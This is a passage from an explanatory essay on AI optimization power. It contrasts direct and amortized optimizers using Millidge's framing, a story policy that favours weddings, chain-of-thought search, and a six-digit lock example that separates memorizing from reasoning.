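Whether the wedding policy or a memorized code counts as a strong optimizer also depends on when the optimizing happened. Beren Millidge's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two kinds of optimizer. A *direct* optimizer searches for a good response to each new situation, as a chess program does by examining possible moves. An *amortized* optimizer learns a mapping from situations to responses during training, then applies it to new situations with little computation. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, for example, used learned guesses about good moves to guide its search.

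A direct chess program needs only the rules and enough computing time. An amortized one has to learn from a very large number of games, and its play in unfamiliar positions depends on how well that learning generalizes. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between goals and habits. *Predictive representations* describes a model of the brain in which goal-directed control plans with a model of the world, while habitual control relies on learned values for actions, without planning.

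The wedding policy could be entirely amortized. Training made weddings more likely because they scored well, and the finished policy may have learned only how to steer a story toward one. On this account, its 10 bits of optimization power are real, but most of the search for a high-scoring ending happened during training. Yudkowsky's measure is the same either way, because it depends only on the outcome.

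Low entropy also doesn't distinguish direct optimizers from amortized ones. A direct optimizer may give the same answer every time because its search keeps finding the same best option, and an amortized one because it has memorized that option. Millidge argues that a network can't easily do a powerful search while producing a single token, because it takes a fixed number of steps per token, though he is uncertain about this. But a model can spread a search over many tokens, and Millidge describes chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, as a way to draw out a basic form of planning. A reasoning model that always gives the same final answer may therefore have compared several alternatives first.

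We could tell the two apart by changing the code on the six-digit lock and leaving new clues. Until then, both policies enter the same digits every time. After the change, a policy that only memorized the old code will keep entering it, and its optimization power will fall from 20 bits to zero, while a policy that works the code out from the clues can open the lock again.
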